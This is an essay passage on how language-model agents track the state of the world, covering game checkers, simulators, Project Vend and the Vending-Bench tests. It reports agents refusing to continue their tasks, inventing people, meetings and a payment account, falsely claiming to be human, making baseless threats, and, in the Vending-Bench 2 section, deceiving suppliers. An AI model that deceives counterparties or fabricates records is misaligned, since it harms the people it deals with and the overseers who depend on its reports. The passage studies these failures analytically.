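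A checker also covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. A holiday plan might pass checks on budget and dates and still be miserable. Kambhampati and colleagues tested their loop on a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time with the best prompting methods. With up to ten rounds of checking, the loop did about six times as well as earlier methods, so most plans presumably still failed. Language models successfully wrote several of the checkers and helped list the ones needed.

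### Filters for illegal moves

In *AutoHarness* (Lou and colleagues, 2026), the model itself writes the program that checks its moves. In an earlier chess tournament between language models, illegal moves had caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. Lou and colleagues had the same model write code to block illegal moves, try it in the game, and revise it when the game reported an error. After a few rounds, the code prevented all illegal moves in 145 text-based games. With this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

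The filter checks every move against the rules, but the model still has to find a good one. Unlike VAL, which needs rules supplied by someone else, the filter contains the model's own understanding of the rules, corrected using feedback from the game.

This kind of correction can miss cases where the filter wrongly blocks a legal move. The game reports an illegal move when the model plays it, but the model never plays a blocked move, so the game can't show that the move was legal. A chess filter that blocked castling but was otherwise correct would never let an illegal move through, and the player would only be somewhat weaker.

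### Search inside a written game

A program that only filters moves can't look ahead, because it doesn't compute what each move leads to. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues gave a language model a description of a game's rules and some records of play, and had it write the game as a Python program. This program lists the legal moves in any position, computes the position after a move, and determines when the game is over and who has won.

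A search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search then uses the program to play. It tries out many continuations from the current position, spends more time on promising ones, and plays the move with the best results. It needs no knowledge of the game beyond what the program provides. For games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the model also writes code to guess what is hidden.

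Lehrach and colleagues tested this on ten games. They had invented four of them, so the model could not have read about those four in training. In nine of the ten games, the search did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. Once the program is finished, the language model doesn't have to track the state, check the rules or choose a move.

If the written rules are wrong, the search cannot discover the error, because it has no other source to check them against. If a chess program leaves out castling, the search will never castle and will not account for the opponent's castling. Allowing an illegal move, such as a pawn capturing the piece directly in front of it, is worse. A search looks for the continuations with the best results, so it will favour any line in which this false rule wins a piece. The more it searches, the more likely it is to find such a line.

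Lehrach and colleagues therefore test the program against recorded games and have the model repair it when the two disagree. This catches mistakes about anything that happened in those games, but if nobody castled in them, the test can't reveal that castling is missing from the program.

### A simulator that says yes

In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) took an agent's actions from a simulated environment and repeated them in the real one, as Li, Wang and colleagues did. The agent succeeded 93% of the time in the real ALFWorld and 97% of the time when an ordinary prompt told a language model to simulate it. But when the researchers repeated the actions from the simulation in the real ALFWorld, only 3% of the attempts succeeded.

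One failure began when the agent used a "put" command in a form that ALFWorld did not accept. The simulating model's response described the object as in place, and its later responses were consistent with this. Its picture of the room was coherent but false, and because the error helped the agent, the result looked like success.

Long and colleagues built a system called Trace2Env to prevent this. A model first reads logs of past sessions and compiles a "worldbook" of rules, examples and a list of facts worth tracking. During a simulation, another model consults the worldbook and proposes both a response and any changes to a stored record of the current state. A program tests these changes on a copy of the record and rejects any that break the rules. The record matters because some changes produce no visible result. Deleting a file may print nothing, but an attempt to read it ten minutes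 later should fail.

With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded in 88% of the simulated ALFWorld tasks, and 85% of the attempts also worked in the real environment. In SciWorld, 60% of the attempts worked, compared with 45% for the ordinary prompt and 85% when the agent used the real environment from the start.

Unusually, Trace2Env treats anything missing from its record as unknown. PDDL-Mind treats it as false, so when David's record stopped early, he counted as having seen no cabinets. That rule works for chess, where a square with no piece listed is empty, but not for a computer that the agent has only partly explored. In Trace2Env, the model is therefore instructed not to report that a file doesn't exist merely because the file isn't in the record. It should first look through the session so far and, if it finds nothing, respond as an ordinary computer set up for the task would. ChatGPT confused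 missing information with false information when it denied Maduro's capture.

It is unclear how much this rule contributes. In tests of single responses in seven other environments, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 69.5 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt, 70.8 with the program and record but no worldbook, 74.4 with the worldbook pasted into the ordinary prompt, and 75.9 with the full system. Most of the gain therefore came from better information about the environment. For the longer tasks, Long and colleagues compare only the full system with the ordinary prompt. The worldbook for ALFWorld came from 40 successful sessions, so the model could have learned from it which commands work, and that alone might explain much of the improvement.

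### A million moves

Checkers and simulators work only where somebody can write down the rules. Another approach is to leave the state tracking to the model, but divide it into steps so small that mistakes are rare, then settle each step by a vote among the model's repeated answers. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with discs of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs require at least 1,048,575.

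A model that is right 99% of the time has practically no chance of getting through a million moves unaided, because errors compound. In Meyerson and colleagues' system, each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the current arrangement of the discs, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle. The model replies with the next move and the resulting arrangement, and the software copies only these from the reply into the next prompt. The model therefore never has to read a long history, but a wrong arrangement would pass straight to the next call.

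To catch such mistakes, the software requests each move several times and counts identical replies as votes. It accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead. Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong votes are for the same answer.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains m wrong votes, it contains m + k right ones, so its probability is

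p^(m+k) · (1 − p)^m.

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is

p^m · (1 − p)^(m+k).

The first probability is (p / (1 − p))^k times the second, whatever m is. Every sequence that ends in the right answer has a mirror image that ends in the wrong one, so the same ratio holds for the total probabilities of the two outcomes. These add up to 1, since the voting ends sooner or later. The probability of accepting the right answer is therefore

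P(right) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99^k to 1. The table shows what this means for the whole puzzle:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96,059,602 | 99% | 4.1 |

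With a required lead of three votes, the system would probably fail. Raising the lead to four takes about a third more calls and makes success nearly certain. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed all the moves without an error.

The formula depends heavily on the votes being independent. Suppose the model usually misreads one arrangement of the discs and gives the right move for it only 10% of the time. With a required lead of four votes, voting would settle on the right move only once in 6,562 attempts. One such arrangement among a million would barely change the model's average accuracy, but it would almost certainly ruin the run. Voting corrects random slips, but it makes a consistent mistake even more likely to be chosen. The software also discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, on the theory that these are signs of confused reasoning. This may remove some of the mistakes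 that votes would share.

The model also didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg further round, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that leaves that disc where it is. A short program could follow this strategy without a language model. As in Schuurmans's system, the model only had to get simple questions right. The result is good evidence that small errors need not add up to failure in very long tasks, but only if somebody can divide the tasks into steps with short answers that can be checked for a match. Replying to a customer's complaint doesn't meet this condition, because two good replies would almost never match word for word.

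### Who wrote the program

The main objection to all these systems is that the program has the world model and the language model only consults it. The theorem on general agents doesn't answer this objection, since it could apply only to the system as a whole. The results give the objection some support. GPT-4 repeatedly tried to pick up a covered block even though VAL was checking its plans against the rules, and in the code world models, the language model isn't used during the game.

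A possible reply is that models increasingly write the program themselves. Yi and colleagues wrote PDDL-Mind's rules by hand, and GPT-4o did worse when it had to invent them. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an approach in which a model drafts the planning rules and a human expert corrects them. In later work by Lou, Lehrach and their colleagues, much of the correction comes from recorded games or the game itself instead of an expert. Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that choose the moves, and these programs did better on average than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 16 single-player games.

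A model that writes correct rules for a newly invented game must have understood the description in some sense, because it can't have copied the program from its training text. I think this partly answers the objection. The model can express an accurate picture of the game, even if it does so only once and the program applies the rules after that.

But a model can know the rules well enough to write them as code and still break them when it plays. Gemini 2.5 Flash could write code that recognised illegal moves, yet it needed that code because it kept making such moves itself. Similarly, models in the grid experiments used their maps to continue a list but apparently not to apply a rule. The code's success also came partly from the errors the game reported. The more rounds of correction a program needs, the less it shows about what the model understood at the start.

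Once such a picture is written down, a different model can use it about as well as the model that wrote it. GPT-5.6 Sol compiled all of Trace2Env's worldbooks and averaged 75.9 with them, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from another company, averaged 75.8.

The reply also covers only the parts of a world model that can be written as explicit rules or records. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, divide an agent's world model into seven parts and propose an explicit form for each:

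| Part of the world model | Proposed explicit form |
|---|---|
| Facts about the subject | A network of linked facts |
| What actions and tools require and do | A PDDL description |
| How the environment responds | A table of states and transitions, or a learned simulator |
| The agent's own abilities and limits | A register of capabilities |
| Other people and agents | An explicit model of each |
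| The task | A maintained statement of the goal |
| Causes and effects | A causal graph |

VAL works from a description of actions, a code world model describes how a game responds, and PDDL-Mind keeps a simple record of what other people have seen. In each case, a rule book or a real environment can show whether the program is right. A statement of the goal is much harder to check. If a user asks for a cheap hotel near the station, the agent can't use a simulator to find out whether the user would mind a shared bathroom.

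An explicit record also needs a way to withdraw old entries, because a record that only grew would eventually contain contradictions. Upreti and colleagues argue that current agents often reinterpret a surprising tool result to fit what they already believed. They recommend methods from the logic of belief revision, which add a new observation and remove whatever contradicts it.

Upreti and colleagues report no experiments, but they predict that agents with explicit world models will do better on measures such as consistency and recovery from errors, even when those agents complete no more tasks than others. They accept that a purely neural agent could in principle do just as well.

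A harder test of the reply would be whether a model can detect when its program is wrong. If the rules of a game changed halfway through, a search that relied on the old program would keep planning under the old rules. A model that detected the change and rewrote the program would be using a picture of the game that the program didn't contain. In the experiments on games, models did rewrite their programs, but only after a failed test or a rejected move had revealed an error.

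## Observations of agents that ran for days or weeks

An agent that runs a shop deals with suppliers, customers and deliveries. Unlike an illegal move in a game, which is flagged at once, an error in the agent's notes can go unnoticed for weeks, perhaps until the shop has lost money.

Watching such agents can reveal things that short experiments miss. An agent's picture of the world may become less accurate over many days, and the agent may then correct it or explain away the evidence against it. Customers and suppliers also do things that no designer thought to test. But the observer sees the combined effect of a model, a prompt, notes, tools and a scaffold, usually in only a few runs. If a shop run by an agent loses money, it is unclear which of these was to blame, or which change helped if several were made before it started to make money. Finding out requires changing one thing at a time,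 as Sinha and colleagues did when they altered only a model's earlier answers.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet where customers paid. The model, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers. Employees of Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company that partnered with Anthropic on the experiment, restocked the shop.

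Claudius could search the web, send emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a messaging service. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius also had tools for keeping notes, for example on its balance and expected cash flow.

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become popular among the staff, without looking up what they cost. It sold the cubes at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

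These mistakes have different causes. The invented account was a false picture of the world, whereas Claudius had been offered a very good price for the soft drink and failed to act on it. The discounts could be either kind of mistake. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have lost track of the plan, or remembered it and given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

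### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

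Claudius then noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes now described a meeting at which the security team told it that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a person. This meeting never took place either. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled staff, stopped claiming to be human and went back to work.

Claudius returned to normal behaviour by recording a meeting that never took place. The invented meeting made its story coherent by explaining why it had claimed to be a person and why it should now stop. A later decision that relied on this note would have been based on a false event.

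From the beginning, the prompt described Claudius as a digital agent and specified that people at Andon Labs would do its physical work. If the scaffold sent this prompt at every step, as scaffolds normally do, this information was in the context when Claudius described its blazer. The Bayesian account of prompts offers one possible explanation for why Claudius wrote as a human anyway. Nearly all the shopkeepers who write to suppliers in the training text are human, so weeks of such messages are evidence that the writer is human too. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the trouble began that afternoon. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

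Parts of the outside description were false as well. Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack, and it did not know that the wholesalers it wrote to were Andon Labs employees. Instructions like these stay the same from day to day and don't contradict each other, so they can give an agent a stable, coherent picture that is wrong. Claudius eventually discovered some of these discrepancies. Anthropic mentions them in connection with the episode but does not claim they caused it.

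### Better records, newer models

Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months up to December. The shop did much better. It opened branches in New York and London, and money-losing weeks became rare.

Several of the changes improved Claudius's records. It got customer relationship software, which keeps track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries, and its inventory always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also set itself reminders, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it follow procedures. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most.

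The evidence for that judgement is thin because many other things changed too. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic kept adjusting the system, so there was no clear boundary between the two phases. The staff who were its customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Nobody ran the old model with the new records, or the new model with the old ones.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, but this probably contributed little. Cash set targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model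 and shared many blind spots. Similarly, when GPT-4 checked its own plans for stacking blocks, it approved most of the bad ones.

Most of the remaining failures involved things the new records did not cover. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new manager, a member of staff claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted the claim and then announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive.

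An agent can use an inventory that shows the cost of every item to avoid selling at a loss, but not to detect that a colleague is lying about a vote. The setup also did badly with customers who had not yet tired of the game. Anthropic gave it to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, and Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent went broke buying things that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

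### A delivery that had not arrived

Before the shop opened, Andon Labs had tested models in a simulated business, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers through a search engine and orders from them by email, and GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculates each item's sales from its price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. A second agent stocks the machine and collects the cash.

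At each step, the model receives the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To keep anything older, it can use a scratchpad for free text, a store of named values, and a database that it can search by meaning. Each model ran the business five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also tried it for five hours. The table shows what some of the businesses were worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock.

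| Who ran the business | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one attempt | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

In its best run, Sonnet tracked how much of each product was left and how fast it sold, and worked out that sales were higher at weekends, which the human player had missed. In its worst runs, it sold nothing.

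The bad runs usually began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. After placing an order, it received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told its assistant to stock the machine. But deliveries could come later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem.

In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model instead concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. The simulation had no way to close a business, so the $2 fee continued, and Sonnet reported it to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Each time the software prompted the model to carry on, it refused, saying the business no longer existed. Its accounts still added up to the $500 it had started with, listing $24 as stolen and $476 as remaining.

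If the business had closed, the rest would make sense, because a company that keeps charging a closed account is taking money it isn't owed. Sonnet's picture of the world was fairly coherent but wrong, and each new charge seemed to confirm it. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly became convinced that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, because it had checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived. It wrote to the supplier every day threatening legal action, and shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second.

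The agent recovered in a few runs. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then, without being given any new information, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the fee, which provides a small test of the argument from survival. With no fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to wait from one day to the next, so the risk of bankruptcy may have kept it active. But Sonnet faced the same risk when it collapsed, and the risk did not correct its mistake about the delivery.

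### Whether the agents ran out of room

Backlund and Petersson argue against the obvious explanation for these failures, that the agents forgot things once their contexts were full. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day a model's context filled up and the average day it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full.

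The correlation is weak evidence because it is based on only nine averages and depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days although its context took 111 days to fill. Without that model, the correlation rises to about 0.81. Even the higher figure doesn't show that full contexts cause failure, because a model that writes little each day gets through more simulated days before its context fills, and may also get through more before it fails.

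At least some of the failures came from the agent misreading information it had, which a larger memory would not prevent. Sonnet's shortest run ended after about 18 days, while its context took 51 days to fill on average, and the email it misread was recent. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 30,000 or 10,000.

The agents also made poor use of their storage. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, with sales, stock levels and a comment on whether the day had been good or bad, but never read any of it back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped it think. The human player wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which a player needs again and can't work out.

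### Too trusting, too suspicious

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It runs for a full simulated year and ranks models by their final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries are late or never come, customers demand refunds, and a reliable supplier can go out of business.

Later models have done far better on Vending-Bench than the early runs would suggest, though the scores of the two versions aren't directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra turned its $500 into an average of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5, which made $11,182, but results vary so much from run to run that the difference could be due to chance. Models still have a lot of room to improve. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research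 group Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, though nobody played the game to get that figure.

A high balance doesn't always mean that an agent has an accurate picture of the world. Andon Labs found that all three of the models it tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This kind of dishonesty is profitable in the simulation. It also means that a false statement in an agent's emails may be a lie rather than a mistake.

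Andon Labs attributed GPT-5.1's poor results mainly to too much trust in its suppliers and its environment, Futurism reports. The model paid one supplier before receiving the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 kept asking whether it was being tested while it ran a simulated vending machine for a year. It recalled from the published paper on the simulation that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. The original simulation did give each product those three values, so the model had a partly accurate picture of its world that came from its weights and not from the prompt. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and a test question when customers complained. It came twelfth, having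 bargained weakly and placed only small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices.

Whether Fable 5.2 was wrong depends on whether its beliefs are compared with the simulated town or with the computer running the test. In the town, the supplier went bankrupt and the customers wanted their money back, but none of them existed outside the simulation. Fable 5.2 was right about the computer, but its score depended on what happened in the town. The test doesn't show that suspicion caused its low rank, because nobody ran the same model without the suspicion. A model with poor commercial judgement might also have placed small orders.

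The suspicion is still a sign of some progress. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that models used to be in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" and often didn't realise they were AIs, but now have a pretty good grasp of their situation. Claudius showed the earlier kind of confusion when it said it would wear a blazer.

### Twenty machines and a notebook

An agent running a more complex business has to record more. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 vending machines in factories, colleges, housing blocks, shops and offices. All the machines share one warehouse, and the agent can choose from 1,372 products. Orders normally take three days to reach the warehouse. Someone then has to carry the goods to the machines, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and has 180 simulated days. Shi and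 colleagues based the customers' behaviour partly on six months of sales from real machines.

The agents could look up stock and sales at any time. They also had a notebook that the software preserved when it compressed older conversation. For comparison, Shi and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that set stock levels from the last 30 days of sales, refilled the machines weekly and tried small price changes. The program used only information that the agents could also see. The models' results are averages over three runs.

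| Who ran the machines | Final worth (thousand yuan) | Share of shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.60% |
| The program | 211 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.60% |

Every run made a profit, so none ended like the one in which Sonnet complained to the FBI. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. The program had an advantage because its designers built in the theory of stock control. But its rules were simple, and it applied them consistently throughout each run.

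Some of the models' mistakes were about the state of the business. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to send goods to seven sites. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total, but had not checked whether they were the right ones. The simulator rejected all 49 of its transfers. Kimi also placed the same order for 21 products six times in a little over a month, although some of them weren't selling. The last time, it bought 80 more of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, even though the warehouse held goods that could have filled them.

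GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected, even though it had a notebook. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines, when only three units were left. The simulator rejected all four transfers, and GLM sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it attempted the same four impossible transfers and corrected them in the same way.

Shi and colleagues warn that these cases don't show how common such mistakes are. They also found that in 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly late in the run than early on. Growth might be expected to speed up if the agents were learning from their records, but the slowdown doesn't prove that they learned nothing, because the weather, the holidays and the stock had also changed. Shi and colleagues propose experiments that add an explicit check of the current state or make corrections permanent.

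### Facts that are stored but not present

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, formally describe one way an agent with good notes can still act badly. They focus on an agent's identity, meaning its name, its role and the rules it must follow, but the argument applies to any set of facts.

A rule in a memory file affects a decision only if something fetches it in time, and many scaffolds search the file only for entries that resemble the current message. If a customer asks Claudius for a tungsten cube at 25% off, the search may return earlier conversations about cubes but miss the rule against selling below cost, because the customer didn't mention cost.

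Perrier and Bennett distinguish two conditions on a set of facts g₁, …, gₖ over a stretch of consecutive steps:

- Occurrence: for every fact gᵢ there is some step at which gᵢ is active.
- Co-instantiation: there is some step at which all of g₁, …, gₖ are active together.

A fact is active if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the other way round. Suppose the cost of a cube is in the context at every even step and the rule against selling at a loss is there at every odd step. Any two consecutive steps satisfy occurrence because each fact is active at one of them, but they don't satisfy co-instantiation because the facts are never active at the same step. If someone asks the agent about the cost and later about the rule, it can answer both questions correctly, but it may still sell the cube at a loss because it never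 has both facts in context together.

They score the two conditions with P_weak, the share of such stretches that satisfy occurrence, and P_strong, the share that satisfy co-instantiation. P_strong cannot be higher than P_weak. In the example, P_weak is 1 and P_strong is 0. Testing an agent's recall one fact at a time measures something close to P_weak, but the agent needs the facts together to act safely.

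Even a high P_strong may not be enough, because it requires only that all the facts were present at some step in the stretch, not necessarily the one at which the agent decided. Shortening the stretch to that single step would fix this. The agent also has to use the facts. Claudius described its clothes even though its prompt probably still included the fact that it was a digital agent. Perrier and Bennett report no experiments, so we don't know how often real agents fail in this way.

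Their account fits several of the cases. Sonnet never reread its daily summaries, so it acted without any information that survived only there. Listing the purchase price next to every item in Claudius's inventory made it more likely that Claudius would have the cost in context when it set a price. GLM's repeated transfers are harder to classify, because the rejection on day 163 may or may not have still been in its context on day 168. A scaffold could settle this by saving the exact context behind each decision. If the rejection was missing, the remedy is to retrieve it in time, but better retrieval would not have helped if GLM repeated the transfers with the rejection in context.
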